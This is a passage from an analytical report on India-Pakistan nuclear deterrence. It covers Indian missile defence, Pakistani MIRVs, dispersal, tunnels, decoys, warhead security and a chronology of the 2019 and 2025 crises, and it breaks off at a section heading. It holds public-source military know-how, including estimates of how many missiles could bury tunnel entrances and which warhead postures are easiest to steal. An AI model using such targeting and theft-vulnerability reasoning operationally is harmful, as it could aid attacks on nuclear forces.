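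Cruise missiles fly too low for the high-altitude interceptors. Because of the curve of the Earth, a radar on a 20 m mast can detect a Babur flying at 50 m from only about 41 km away, leaving the battery about two and a half minutes to respond. Radar aircraft can spot it much sooner, but India is short of them. The S-400, the Barak-8 and fighters can all shoot down a subsonic cruise missile once they find it. India would also need these defences to watch for Pakistan's surviving nuclear bombers.

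### Several warheads on one missile

Pakistan's most direct answer to India's missile defence is the Ababeel, a missile with a declared range of 2,200 km that is meant to carry several warheads. After the motor burns out, a small stage turns and releases the warheads one by one, giving each a slightly different speed or direction. To land two warheads 50 km apart after another 400 seconds of flight, the stage has to change the speed of one by only 125 m/s (50,000 m ÷ 400 s). India's interceptors engage after the release, so they have to hit every warhead.

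Pakistan has announced only two tests of the missile, in January 2017 and October 2023. After the first, it said the missile was meant to keep Pakistan's ballistic missile force effective against the region's growing missile defences. The head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2018 that this test had demonstrated South Asia's first MIRV payload. Others doubted that Pakistan had small enough warheads, or that one flight could prove much, and Pakistan has published no data showing warheads arriving at separate targets. Masood and colleagues, who have no reason to understate Pakistan's abilities, still list its MIRV capability as "under development".

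If the Ababeel works and carries three warheads, and five of the missiles survived an Indian strike, India would have to stop 15 warheads. With an 80 per cent chance of stopping each one, it would stop all 15 only 3.5 per cent of the time, and three would get through on average.

But an Ababeel is also a better target on the ground, since one hit destroys three warheads. The table compares three forces that Pakistan might build. India again has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each missile before launch and an 80 per cent chance of stopping each warhead afterwards.

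| Pakistan's force | Total warheads | Chance that India destroys every missile on the ground | Chance that no warhead gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 missiles, one warhead each | 50 | 0.5% | 36% |
| 17 missiles, three warheads each | 51 | 17% | 43% |
| 50 missiles, three warheads each | 150 | 0.5% | 8% |

If Pakistan moved its existing warheads onto fewer missiles, India's task would become slightly easier. Multiple warheads per missile help Pakistan if it also keeps many missiles, or if India runs out of interceptors, a possibility not included in these calculations. The third force would use 150 of Pakistan's estimated 170 warheads.

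Because each Ababeel carries three warheads, it would be the missile that India most wanted to destroy early and that Pakistan could least risk leaving in its garage. Naval News reports that India has begun a third phase of its missile defence programme, with one interceptor, the AD-AM, intended for missiles with multiple warheads and another, the AD-AH, for hypersonic missiles.

### Shield or second half of a first strike

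The Indian case for missile defence starts from no first use. A country that promises to wait for a nuclear attack before using its own nuclear weapons has an obvious interest in protecting its leaders, command posts and as many people as it can. India also has to consider accidental or unauthorised launches, and China. Shukla adds that India can't count on allies to help shoot missiles down, as Israel could in 2024. The defence ministry says the additional S-400s are meant to counter "enemy long-range air vectors targeting vital areas", according to IANS's *Russia fulfilling obligations* (2026).

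Pakistani critics look at what India's missile defences could do. The interceptors would make little difference if Pakistan fired everything at once, although a country pledged to no first use has to be ready to absorb a massive first attack. They would be most effective against the few missiles that survived an Indian first strike. When Modi announced Mission Sudarshan Chakra, he said it would also hit back at an attacker, which did nothing to separate defence from offence.

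This argument is sound about capability but proves little about India's intent, because India could face a small attack without having attempted a disarming strike. Pakistan might fire a single warning shot, or a rogue officer might launch one missile. Conventional attack is the more pressing danger. Pakistan has already sent drones and Fatah missiles at Indian bases, which is enough to justify buying the S-400 and the Barak-8. The AD-1 and AD-2 interceptors matter more to the nuclear balance, but they are designed to stop missiles with ranges of up to 5,000 km, so Pakistan is not the only threat they are meant to counter.

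In a crisis, Pakistan would find it hard to tell whether India was preparing to defend itself or to launch a disarming strike. India would bring its S-400 batteries to full readiness in either case, whether it expected another night of Fatah missiles or planned to strike first. Tanzeela Khalil, a researcher in Islamabad, warns in the Stimson Center's *Air Defense in South Asia* (2026) that an adversary can mistake defensive moves for offensive ones. Where India puts its interceptors in peacetime would be more revealing. Batteries around Delhi and the main air bases mainly protect India's ability to retaliate. A screen over dozens of cities, which is closer to the goal of Mission Sudarshan Chakra for 2035, would be most valuable against an arsenal that India had already reduced.

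## How Pakistan protects its nuclear forces

Pakistan can survive an Indian attack without hiding every missile, as long as India can't be sure of destroying nearly all of them. It therefore spreads its weapons out, moves them and stores them underground. Some of these measures make it harder for Pakistan's leaders to keep the weapons safe and under control.

### What Pakistanis say they fear

Khan (2026), a researcher at the Islamabad think tank CISS, describes a growing belief that India is moving towards a nuclear first-strike doctrine. Khan thinks that Indian warheads kept ready to fire would give Pakistan a "use-it-or-lose-it" dilemma in a crisis. Khan calculates that India could keep 72 warheads ready, 48 on three submarines and 24 on Agni-V missiles, but acknowledges that this figure counts spaces for warheads. SIPRI assigns only 36 warheads to the submarine and Agni-V missiles combined.

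Akhtar thinks India's precise missiles and missile defences oblige Pakistan to make sure it could still retaliate "under degraded conditions". Akhtar also worries that AI-enabled surveillance will leave leaders less time, and that a false alarm could push them into escalating too soon.

Other Pakistani scholars fear a disarming strike with conventional weapons. Khan, Masood and Saqib (2025) argue that India's conventional strategic weapons will give it an advantage in "counterforce and first-strike scenarios". If Pakistan responded to such an attack with nuclear weapons, it would be the first to use them.

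The people closest to the arsenal show much less fear in public. At a seminar on 30 May 2025, recorded in CISS's *Youm-e-Takbeer 2025* (2025), Khalid Kidwai called nuclear weapons "the great equalizer" and pointed out that India had not attempted its Cold Start ground offensive in 2019 or 2025. A year later, another adviser to the National Command Authority, Lieutenant General Mazhar Jamil, warned that India's missiles would one day threaten Western capitals, according to CISS (2026). Neither speech is strong evidence of what the two men think in private, since an official whose job is to deter India would be unlikely to say publicly that India could disarm Pakistan.

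Pakistan has also long feared that the United States would try to seize its warheads. Kristensen and colleagues note that the Pentagon reportedly drew up plans to do so if Pakistan lost control of them. In May 2011, American forces flew deep into Pakistan by helicopter, killed Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad and left before Pakistani forces could stop them. Guards and secrecy protect a warhead store against such a raid, but guards can't stop an Indian missile.

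### Garages, launchers and night driving

Pakistan may have eight or nine missile garrisons, according to Kristensen and colleagues, with four or five near the Indian border for short-range missiles and the rest further inland. If Pakistan divided its 126 land-based launchers evenly among nine garrisons, each would have 14. The launchers are probably spread less evenly, because Pano Aqil alone has garage space for about 50 vehicles, although some of that space is probably for support trucks.

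Additional launchers give India more targets to cover with its limited supply of warheads once they leave their garages, but Pakistan also needs warheads to arm them. It has an estimated 170 warheads, eight more than its 162 launchers and aircraft. Building warheads for another 24 launchers, at 5 to 10 a year, would take roughly two and a half to five years.

Moving the launchers makes India's information about their locations out of date. Pakistan fired a Ghaznavi missile at night in 2019, which suggests its crews train to operate when ordinary cameras can't see them. Radar can still detect them, and launchers on the road are also exposed to accidents, breakdowns and ambush.

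The Ghauri missile is the weakest part of the mobile force. Crews have to load its liquid fuel before launch, so it needs extra vehicles and a longer stop in one place. Twenty-four of the 76 longer-range launchers carry it. Kristensen and colleagues think solid-fuel Shaheen missiles may eventually replace it.

### Tunnels and dummies

At Gujranwala and Pano Aqil, covered passages appear to connect the weapons bunker to the hall where crews load missiles. Akro and Khuzdar have covered ramps leading underground. A crew could therefore take a stored warhead and fit it to a missile out of view of satellites. The covers would also prevent India from confirming that the warheads were still in the bunker, and that confirmation might have reassured it in a crisis.

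Tunnels protect their contents from most blasts, but their locations are fixed. The storage area in the hills near Sargodha has at least ten visible entrances. India could try to bury these entrances, rather than destroy what is inside, by aiming two conventional missiles at each, or at least 20 in total. If that worked, Pakistan would have to dig its weapons out, which might take hours or days. The delay would help India only if it could watch the entrances and strike again.

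Decoys would make India waste warheads in a disarming strike. There is no public count of Pakistan's dummy launchers, but if Pakistan put one convincing dummy on the road for each of its 76 longer-range launchers, India would face 152 targets with the 104 warheads on its land-based ballistic missiles.

- Targets India could not attack: 152 − 104 = 48.
- Real launchers among them, on average: 48 ÷ 2 = 24.

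Those 24 would survive even if India knew where all 152 vehicles were and never missed. The dummies would need drivers, escorts and radios to be convincing. India might also count them as real and conclude that Pakistan was preparing a much larger attack than it was.

Real launchers with conventional missiles hide nuclear launchers better than decoys do. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that even at a base with a nuclear role, most launchers might be for conventional missions.

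### Aircraft away from their bases

Pakistan's 36 nuclear-capable Mirages fly from two bases, Masroor near Karachi and Rafiqui in Punjab. There may be a weapons store 5 km from Masroor. The F-16s at Sargodha, if they have a nuclear role, probably rely on the store in the hills 10 km to the south. A truck could bring bombs to the runway in about 15 minutes, or the aircraft could collect them at other bases near underground stores.

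Clary and Narang list 78 usable airfields, more than twice the number of Mirages, so India could not tell which fields to hit without seeing the aircraft land. The aircraft could also land on motorways. But each site needs fuel, mechanics and a way to bring in the bomb, and a guarded convoy heading for a closed stretch of motorway would attract attention.

The JF-17, a newer fighter that Pakistan builds with China, could make it harder for India to target Pakistan's nuclear aircraft. Pakistan has more than 100 of them, and in 2023 one was photographed with what looked like a Ra'ad nuclear-capable cruise missile. If the JF-17 takes over the nuclear role, India would have to treat every one as a possible nuclear bomber. The Ra'ad-II's declared range of 600 km would let pilots fire from inside Pakistan, though by July 2025 there was no evidence that either version of the missile was in service.

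### Radio silence and spare links

A launcher crew can receive orders by radio without sending a signal that India could use to locate it. But if the crew never replies, headquarters can't tell whether it has heard an order or is still alive. A landline lets the crew reply without using a radio, but only where Pakistan has already laid a cable, and India might know of those places. A motorcycle courier could also carry messages, but would take two and a half hours to travel 100 km at 40 km/h.

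India could also attack the communication links. If Pakistan had three separate ways to reach a crew, and each had a 70 per cent chance of surviving, at least one would survive 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3³). If all three ran through one headquarters, a single missile could cut them all. Duplicate headquarters would solve that problem but give more people the means to send a launch order, including a false one.

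Pakistan publishes almost nothing about how it protects its nuclear forces. Ali Sarwar Naqvi, a former ambassador who directs the Center for International Strategic Studies (CISS), calls the command system "secure, resilient, and continually updated", but outsiders cannot check this claim.

### Cruise missiles at sea

A nuclear-armed submarine would be hidden from most of India's new surveillance, because cameras and radar can't detect a submarine that stays deep. Pakistan doesn't have one yet, though SIPRI tentatively expects Pakistan's submarine-launched cruise missile, the Babur-3, to enter service in 2027. Pakistan has tested the missile twice, but both times it said only that the missile was fired from an underwater "platform", so the tests don't prove that a Pakistani submarine can launch it.

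Pakistan's three French-designed Agosta-90B submarines are the most likely first carriers of the Babur-3. Pakistan has also ordered eight Hangor-class submarines from China, four to be built there and four in Karachi. The first arrived in Karachi in June 2026 (Hussain, 2026, *Pakistan welcomes submarine at Karachi Port*), about three years later than Pakistan had first expected. In September it hit a distant target with an anti-ship cruise missile, according to Radio Pakistan's *PNS/M HANGOR conducts maiden live weapon firing* (2026). That missile was conventional, and no Hangor is publicly known to have fired a Babur-3.

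If Pakistan could keep a third of its submarines at sea, the three Agostas would provide one boat on patrol. Adding all eight Hangors would raise that to three or four. The Babur-3 has a declared range of 450 km, enough to hit Mumbai from well offshore. Delhi is more than 800 km from the sea and out of reach. At about 270 metres a second, the missile would take 28 minutes to fly 450 km, which would give Indian fighters some chance to intercept it.

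Pakistani and foreign writers disagree about whether this is enough. Khan considers a ballistic missile submarine necessary for the survival of Pakistan's deterrent. Fornasiero (2026), in *India-Pakistan Deterrence Is Not About Counting Submarines*, calls fears about India's growing fleet "misplaced" because Pakistan has never relied on matching it. Fornasiero has the better argument on that point, since India's submarines protect its ability to retaliate but don't help it find trucks in Balochistan. Fornasiero also counts sea-based cruise missiles among Pakistan's means of deterrence, but as of late 2026 these are still only planned.

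Pakistan would also want to use its diesel-electric submarines against Indian warships in a conventional war, so India would hunt them. Khan warns that sinking a submarine that might carry nuclear weapons could look like an attack on the country's ability to retaliate. Pakistan would depend on China for parts and support as well. *Pakistan’s first Chinese submarine set to boost naval capability* (Pasricha, 2026) presents the Hangor as one example of how much Pakistan's military modernisation relies on Chinese supplies.

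### The Army Rocket Force Command

In August 2025, three months after the fighting with India, Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif announced a new Army Rocket Force Command to handle Pakistan's conventional missiles. The nuclear missiles remain with the Army Strategic Forces Command.

Its main weapons are the Fatah series. The table sets each one beside nuclear-capable missiles that broadly resemble it in type and range.

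| Fatah missile | Type | Range (km) | Similar nuclear-capable missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatah-I | Guided rocket | About 140 | Nasr (70 km), Abdali (200 km) |
| Fatah-II | Ballistic | 400–450 | Ghaznavi (300 km), Shaheen-I (750 km) |
| Fatah-IV | Cruise | 750 | Babur-1A (450 km), Babur-2 (900 km, in development) |

The command is meant to give Pakistan a way to hit back hard without nuclear weapons. Kidwai said in September 2025 that it would raise the nuclear threshold by adding a layer between conventional operations and nuclear use, Dawn reported. Naeem Salik, who heads another Islamabad institute, told Fornasiero that Pakistan had strengthened its conventional forces partly for that purpose. This is plausible because a government with several hundred conventional missiles can answer an Indian strike on an air base in kind, and so has less need to threaten nuclear use.

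Akhtar also expects the command to separate conventional from nuclear missiles more clearly. Formally it does, because different officers now give the orders, but an Indian analyst would see much less difference in a satellite image. Fatah-I and Fatah-II launchers are four-axle trucks carrying tubes, like the Nasr's. The older missiles are also still dual-capable, so a Ghaznavi truck could be on a conventional mission even though it belongs to the nuclear command.

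Pakistan could make the separation between its conventional and nuclear missile forces visible by keeping Fatah launchers at their own bases, away from any nuclear warhead store, and by no longer assigning conventional missions to its nuclear missiles. India could then attack one force with less risk of hitting the other. But Fatah trucks that resemble nuclear launchers serve as decoys at no extra cost, and Pakistan would lose that protection. Its leaders have not said whether they prefer the decoys or a visible separation.

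### Safe from India or safe from thieves

In 2013 Samar Mubarakmand, a scientist who had headed Pakistan's missile complex, said that Pakistan stored each warhead in three or four parts at three or four places and assembled it only "at the eleventh hour". A thief would have to rob several guarded sites and know how to assemble the parts.

Storing a warhead's parts at separate sites also makes it more vulnerable to attack. If a warhead needed parts from three sites, and each site had an 80 per cent chance of surviving an Indian strike, all three would survive only 51 per cent of the time (0.8³). With four sites, the figure is 41 per cent. Pakistan could improve these odds by keeping spare sets of parts in more places, but each would need guards.

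Putting warheads together and sending them out reverses the problem.

| Where the warhead is | What India would have to destroy | What a thief or rogue officer would need |
|---|---|---|
| In parts at several sites | One site with an essential part | Parts from every site |
| Complete, in a bunker | The bunker or its exits | Access to one bunker |
| On a launcher in a garrison | The garage | One truck inside the fence |
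| On a launcher on the road | A truck in an unknown place | One truck outside the fence |
| On a submarine at sea | The submarine | Help from the crew |

Pakistan still stores its warheads apart from their launchers, and Khan thinks a launch under that arrangement would take days to weeks. This is hard to reconcile with Kidwai's 2024 claim of an "operationally ready nuclear capability", or with a Nasr missile force meant to stop an Indian advance that could begin within days. Either Pakistan can assemble its weapons faster than Khan's table implies, or it would have to start assembling them early in a crisis.

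The length of a dispersal matters as much as its size. To compare dispersals, suppose, purely for illustration, that each armed launcher has a one in 100,000 chance of a serious security incident on each day outside its base.

- 76 launchers out for 3 days: 228 launcher-days, a 0.2 per cent chance of an incident.
- 76 launchers out for 30 days: 2,280 launcher-days, 2.3 per cent.
- 8 launchers out all year: 2,920 launcher-days, 2.9 per cent.

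Unlike Pakistan's present posture, a small permanent patrol would protect it against a surprise attack. Based on these numbers, a year of patrols would carry a slightly higher risk of an incident than sending out the whole force for a month.

According to Pakistan, only the National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister, can order nuclear use. The Strategic Plans Division (SPD) works under it, passes on its orders, and controls the storage and all movement of the weapons. Pakistani officials have also described a security force of about 25,000, background checks on staff, rules against handling a weapon alone, and electronic codes that a crew needs to arm one. Outsiders have not inspected the codes or seen how they would work once Pakistan had sent out its launchers.

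American officials have been the most prominent doubters of Pakistan's nuclear security. In October 2022, President Joe Biden called Pakistan "one of the most dangerous nations in the world" and questioned the cohesion of its nuclear control. Pakistan immediately rejected the remark. The Pentagon's intelligence agency had already said that Pakistan was improving its nuclear security, and the agency's 2025 assessment did not mention the subject.

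The worry about insiders has some basis. Militants fought their way into a naval air base in Karachi in 2011 and the Minhas air base at Kamra in 2012. In 2014, a group that included serving naval personnel tried to seize a frigate in Karachi. None of the attackers is known to have reached a nuclear weapon. The frigate attempt is still worrying because the navy hopes to put nuclear warheads on submarines, where a few insiders would pose a greater threat and the guards could not call for help.

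In 2011 the American journalists Jeffrey Goldberg and Marc Ambinder reported that Pakistan, fearing that the United States might seize its nuclear weapons, was moving them in ordinary vans, in normal traffic and with little protection, to hide them from American intelligence. Pakistan dismissed the report. If the report was true, this made the weapons easier for others to steal.

### Is the alarm overstated?

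Pakistan's peacetime behaviour suggests that it doesn't expect a surprise Indian attack. It keeps all its warheads in storage, and its estimated arsenal has stayed at 170 warheads since 2023 while India's has grown. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also notes that recent official commemorations have played down nuclear weapons. Pakistani planners could still fear a strike during a crisis and expect enough warning to disperse their nuclear forces first.

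Some of the arsenal's growth has other explanations. Pakistan built the Nasr to stop Indian tanks. The SPD advises on strategy but also runs weapons development and the budget, so it benefits from spending on the threats it describes. Some Pakistani accounts of the threat are also aimed at foreign governments. Masood and colleagues spend much of their paper urging Western governments to worry about India's long-range missiles and complaining that sanctions fall on Pakistan's programme instead.

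Range helps show whether Pakistan is developing a missile out of fear of an Indian disarming strike. Delhi is about 1,600 km from the western edge of Balochistan, which may be too far for the Shaheen-II if Pakistan's figure of 1,500 km is right. The Shaheen-III could easily reach Delhi from there, so its crews have much more territory to hide in. An intercontinental missile would not offer the same benefit, so fear of a disarming strike would not explain a decision to build one. American officials said in January 2025 that Pakistan was "several years to a decade" from having such a missile, and Pakistan has built a new test stand that could suit large rocket motors. Kristensen and colleagues want more evidence before accepting that Pakistan intends to build one.

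The tunnels, covered ramps and extra garages are easier to connect to that fear. Pakistan added garages at Pano Aqil and Khuzdar in 2017, before Clary and Narang published their thesis and well before the Indian Army said anything about AI. Pakistan was already hiding its weapons before new Indian sensors gave it more reason to do so.

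## The crises of 2019 and 2025

Since both countries tested nuclear weapons, India has carried out air strikes on Pakistan in two crises, in February 2019 and May 2025. Christopher Clary, in a paper for the Stimson Center, counts these as the only times one nuclear-armed state has used air power on another's territory. Each crisis began with an attack by militants in Kashmir and, with American help, ended within days of India's first strike. India did not try to disarm Pakistan in either crisis, but both offer evidence of how the two governments signal and misread each other under pressure.

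### February 2019: Pulwama, Balakot and a captured pilot

On 14 February 2019 a Kashmiri militant drove a car full of explosives into a convoy of Indian paramilitary forces in Pulwama district. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood (2026) counts 46 dead, while Clary counts 40. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed responsibility. India was less than two months from a general election, and Modi's government promised to retaliate.

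Early on 26 February 2019, twelve Indian Mirage 2000 jets spent four minutes in Pakistani airspace and bombed what India called a training camp near Balakot. India described the site as a non-military target and said the operation was over. The strike went well beyond India's response in 2016, when soldiers raided militant staging posts just across the Line of Control. Pakistan avoided having to retaliate in 2016 by denying that the raids took place, but it could not deny an air strike outside Kashmir.

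Kristensen and Korda list the Mirage 2000 as one of the two types of aircraft that would deliver India's nuclear bombs. A Pakistani radar operator who recognised the twelve jets as Mirages could not have told from that whether they were carrying nuclear or conventional weapons.

Pakistani aircraft crossed the Line of Control the next morning. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot, Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman. India said it had shot down a Pakistani F-16, which Pakistan denied. That morning an Indian air-defence crew also shot down one of India's own helicopters by mistake, killing the six airmen on board.

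Pakistan also drew attention to its nuclear weapons. A senior official mentioned a meeting of the National Command Authority and added, "I hope you know what the [National Command Authority] means". Kristensen and colleagues call this a thinly veiled nuclear threat. Sood dates the signal to 27 February, the day of the air battle. But the official also told India to "wait for that surprise", which suggests he spoke before Pakistan's jets attacked.

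Reuters reported in March 2019 that India had threatened to fire at least six missiles at Pakistan, and that Pakistan had promised to fire three times as many back. Nothing in the report suggested that the missiles were nuclear. On 27 February Pakistan's foreign secretary interrupted a briefing for the American, British and French ambassadors to say that India had moved a missile unit closer to the border. Sood notes that India's shortest-range Prithvi missile carried only conventional warheads by then, while longer-range versions stayed with the nuclear forces. A report that a Prithvi unit had moved would therefore not have shown whether nuclear weapons were involved.

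The Indian Navy said on 17 March 2019 that it had switched its carrier group and "nuclear submarines" from an exercise to operational deployment. "Nuclear" can describe a submarine's propulsion or its weapons. India then had two nuclear-powered submarines, the missile submarine Arihant and an attack submarine leased from Russia. The statement did not establish that Arihant was at sea with nuclear warheads.

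According to Sood, Indian officials told the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, that Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack and that India was considering its own escalation. Pakistan's army chief told the US national security adviser, John Bolton, that India had been the first to deploy nuclear weapons. Pompeo wrote in a memoir that it took "a few hours" to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Sood suspects some exaggeration, and there is no public evidence that either country had moved warheads. If the account is roughly right, correcting the mistake took many times longer than a missile's five-minute flight.

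On 28 February Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, announced that Pakistan would return the pilot, Varthaman, as a "peace gesture", and he was home the next evening. India had demanded his return, so both governments could claim success. They were lucky that he had survived. If he had died, Khan would have had no concession as easy to make, and Modi would have faced an election under pressure to avenge his death.

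### From Pahalgam to the strikes of 7 May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in a meadow popular with tourists near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. The Resistance Front, an offshoot of the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed the attack and later withdrew the claim. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and suggested that India had staged the attack.

Pakistan also offered to take part in a neutral investigation, and India refused. For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, a study for the London think tank BASIC, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former officers from the two countries. Some of the Indians said India refused because it had given Pakistan evidence after the 2008 Mumbai attack and seen little result. Pakistanis took the refusal as a sign that India wanted to avoid scrutiny.

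On 23 April India suspended the treaty on sharing the waters of the Indus river system. Pakistan replied that it would treat any attempt to divert the water as an act of war. On 3 May it tested the Abdali, a short-range nuclear-capable missile, and its leaders praised the readiness of their strategic forces. Sood writes that reports of a National Command Authority meeting were the only nuclear signal of the crisis, but the Abdali test looks like another.

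Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites it linked to militants, five in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in Punjab. The Indian Army appears to have used guided artillery and drones against the seven sites nearest to Indian-administered Kashmir. The air force attacked Muridke and Bahawalpur, deeper in Punjab, with French-made SCALP cruise missiles and HAMMER glide bombs, and debris suggests it also used BrahMos missiles. The operation took 25 minutes. India then told Pakistan's director general of military operations that it had hit only militant sites and would stop unless Pakistan escalated.

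Pakistani fighters and air defences shot down several Indian aircraft that night. The table compares the main claims about losses.

| Loss | India | Pakistan | Outside estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian aircraft on 7 May | Some; no number given | 5, later 6 | At least 2 (Ladwig); up to 4 (Clary) |
| Deaths in the strikes of 7 May | Over 100 militants | 31, later 40 civilians | No reliable count |
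| Deaths near the Line of Control, 7–10 May | – | – | More than 50 (Clary) |

*The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, published by the American research institute NBR, lists the four jets as a Rafale, a Mirage, a MiG-29 and a Sukhoi-30. Ladwig considers only two losses well supported. India's figure for dead militants is doubtful, because Pakistan had two weeks' warning and had reportedly reduced the number of people at likely targets. Akhtar cites an International Crisis Group figure of almost 70 deaths for the whole conflict. Pakistan's count of 40 and Clary's of 50 add up to more than that, so some of the counts must overlap or be too high.

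An Indian defence attaché later said that India lost aircraft because its political leaders had ruled out attacks on Pakistani military sites that night. According to Ladwig, senior commanders denied political interference. Either way, India sent its jets up against intact Pakistani radars and missile batteries. India would have every reason to attack those defences before a disarming strike, so Pakistan had some grounds to conclude that this attack was limited.

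### Two nights of drones

Clary thinks the fighting could have ended on 7 May, after India hit its targets and Pakistan shot down Indian jets. Instead, Pakistan apparently sent drones against 15 places in India that night. On the morning of 8 May India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars, including one at Lahore, and said it had responded "in the same domain, with the same intensity".

Pakistan's government had denied sending any drones, so the Indian attack looked unprovoked to the Pakistani public. Pakistan's military spokesman said that India had "lost the plot". Clary argues that even Pakistanis who believed India's account might have thought its reply excessive, because Pakistan's drones had flown against fairly small Indian cities, while India's had gone to Karachi and Lahore, the two largest cities in Pakistan.

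Pakistan attacked again the next night, at 36 locations by NBR's count, and India again targeted radars. Drone attacks are easy to deny, but Pakistan's denial made India's response look like the first attack and put Pakistan's leaders under more pressure to retaliate.

### The night of 9–10 May

On 8 May the US vice-president, J.D. Vance, called the conflict "none of our business". The next day he phoned Modi to warn of "a high probability for dramatic escalation", after what CNN called alarming intelligence.

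Nobody has said publicly what the intelligence was. Sood links the American alarm partly to reports that Pakistan was about to convene its National Command Authority. Clary's chronology rules that out, because Vance called more than ten hours before the first such report. Clary suggests that the United States might have seen Pakistan preparing to launch short-range ballistic missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear weapons. Conventional launch preparations alone seem unlikely to have worried Washington so much, but a change in nuclear readiness remains a guess.

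The table gives the main events in Pakistani time, which is half an hour behind Indian time. Most of the times come from Clary, but the time of the later Indian strikes comes from Ladwig.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 May, 9:00 pm | Vance calls Modi |
| About midnight | India apparently intercepts a Pakistani missile near Sirsa |
| 10 May, after 1:10 am | High-speed missiles attack air bases in Indian Punjab, according to India |
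| 1:45 am | Pakistan says India has fired six missiles that landed in India |
| 2:30 am | India strikes Nur Khan air base, near Islamabad |
| 7:30 am | Reuters reports that Pakistan's prime minister has called a meeting of the National Command Authority |
| 8:00 am | Washington publishes its account of a call to Pakistan's army chief |
| 8:45 am | Pakistan tries the military hotline; India doesn't answer |
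| 9:30–10:00 am | India strikes Sargodha, Jacobabad and Bholari |
| 10:30 am | Pakistan's defence minister says no such meeting is scheduled |
| 3:00 pm | The two militaries agree to stop |
| 4:30 pm | The ceasefire takes effect |

It is unclear which side escalated first that night. No evidence supports Pakistan's claim that six Indian missiles had landed in India. Clary suggests that Pakistan might have been creating a pretext for its own missile attack, or might have misread real signs that India was about to strike. A misreading would be more worrying for nuclear stability, because the same mistake about a disarming strike could lead Pakistan to fire nuclear missiles.

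India struck at least eleven sites with BrahMos, SCALP and other precision weapons, and used drones to confuse and attack air defences. Pakistan fired Fatah-I and Fatah-II missiles and launched larger attack drones. It claimed to have hit 26 targets, but Clary thinks many or perhaps all of its ballistic missiles probably missed or were intercepted.

### Was there a National Command Authority meeting?

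Pakistan's National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons, probably did not meet during the 2025 crisis, although the public record is contradictory. Pakistan's military told Reuters that the prime minister had called a meeting. Three hours later the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said that none was scheduled. On television he described nuclear use as "a very distant possibility". Kristensen and colleagues still write that the prime minister reportedly convened the authority, and they note Asif's denial.

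Akhtar thinks Pakistan was deliberately showing restraint by not holding the meeting. Clary thinks Pakistan's leaders probably wanted more time to arrange a ceasefire, and that announcing the meeting might have prompted the call between the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir. Both explanations could be true, since Pakistan could gain Washington's attention by announcing a meeting and then reduce the danger by not holding it.

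The announcement doesn't seem to have restrained India. If Ladwig's timing of the second wave is right, India hit Sargodha, which has long been associated with Pakistan's nuclear forces, at least two hours after Reuters reported the meeting. India may already have ordered the attack, or may have judged that the announcement was meant for Washington.

### Which of the bases had nuclear missions?

Kristensen and Korda write that India struck Pakistani air and missile bases they believe have nuclear missions, but they don't name the bases. Their column on Pakistan's arsenal, written with Kristensen's colleagues, points to five candidates.

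| Site | Possible nuclear role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rafiqui air base | Two squadrons of Mirages, the likeliest nuclear aircraft | India claimed a strike and Pakistan confirmed an attack; no visible damage |
| Masroor air base | Three Mirage squadrons; possible weapons store nearby | Not on India's list, but in later repair contracts |
| Mushaf air base, Sargodha | F-16s, nuclear role uncertain | Craters in the runway |
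| Shahbaz air base, Jacobabad | F-16s, nuclear role uncertain | Damaged hangar |
| Sargodha missile garrison and tunnels | Missile training; possible weapons storage | Included in repair contracts; India denied hitting the nearby Kirana Hills |

The evidence of damage is weakest at the two bases with the strongest nuclear connection, Rafiqui and Masroor. Missiles clearly hit Sargodha and Jacobabad, but the case for a nuclear role there depends on the F-16, which Kristensen and colleagues leave out of their count of nuclear aircraft because they are too unsure of its nuclear role. "Bases that may have nuclear missions" would therefore be a safer description than SIPRI's.

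No public evidence suggests that India was targeting nuclear weapons. India aimed at runways, hangars, radars and command posts, all of which matter in a conventional air war. None of the eleven sites India named was a missile garrison. Ladwig accepts the reports of hits on tunnel entrances near Sargodha, but still describes the campaign as "bounded punishment", a series of precise strikes with strict limits on targets and duration.

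Nur Khan air base is in Chaklala, the same military district as the Strategic Plans Division, the headquarters that runs Pakistan's nuclear forces. The division's offices are more than a kilometre from the base. India knew how sensitive the area was. Air Marshal Bharti told reporters, "Mind you: Chaklala is Islamabad". When the analyst Ankit Panda asked whether India was "knocking on the nuclear door", Clary answered that it was still several doors away.

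Indian missiles land within metres of their targets, so Indian planners could regard the kilometre between the air base and the headquarters as a wide margin. But a BrahMos covers that distance in just over a second, so officers inside the headquarters could not have known until the missiles landed that the air base was the target. Indian media later reported intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan feared attacks on its command system next. The reports come from one side, but the fear would have been reasonable.

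### How the ceasefire came about

Rubio called Munir before 8 am on 10 May and offered American help in starting talks between India and Pakistan. Pakistan has long wanted outside involvement in the Kashmir dispute, which India has long resisted, so the offer had some value to Munir. Clary thinks that Munir agreed during that call to seek a ceasefire, or that Pakistan's foreign minister did so soon afterwards. Pakistan could hardly have known by then what damage its missiles had done.

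According to an Indian journalist close to the government, Rubio told India that Pakistan was willing to stop, and India's foreign minister insisted that any proposal come through the military hotline. Pakistan's director general of military operations had first tried to call his Indian counterpart at 8:45 am. Officially, the counterpart was in meetings, but India was probably deciding what to say. The two spoke briefly at 12:45 pm and reached an agreement at 3 pm, more than six hours after the first attempt.

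President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did and said the United States had mediated it. India maintains that it agreed to the ceasefire directly with Pakistan. Both accounts are partly right, because the officers settled the terms on their direct line, but Washington had been carrying messages between the two governments for hours. Trump has since claimed repeatedly to have prevented a nuclear war, which goes well beyond the public evidence. India also denied agreeing to the talks at a neutral site that Rubio announced, which gives Pakistan less reason to accept a similar offer next time.

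### Two weeks' warning and no hunt for launchers

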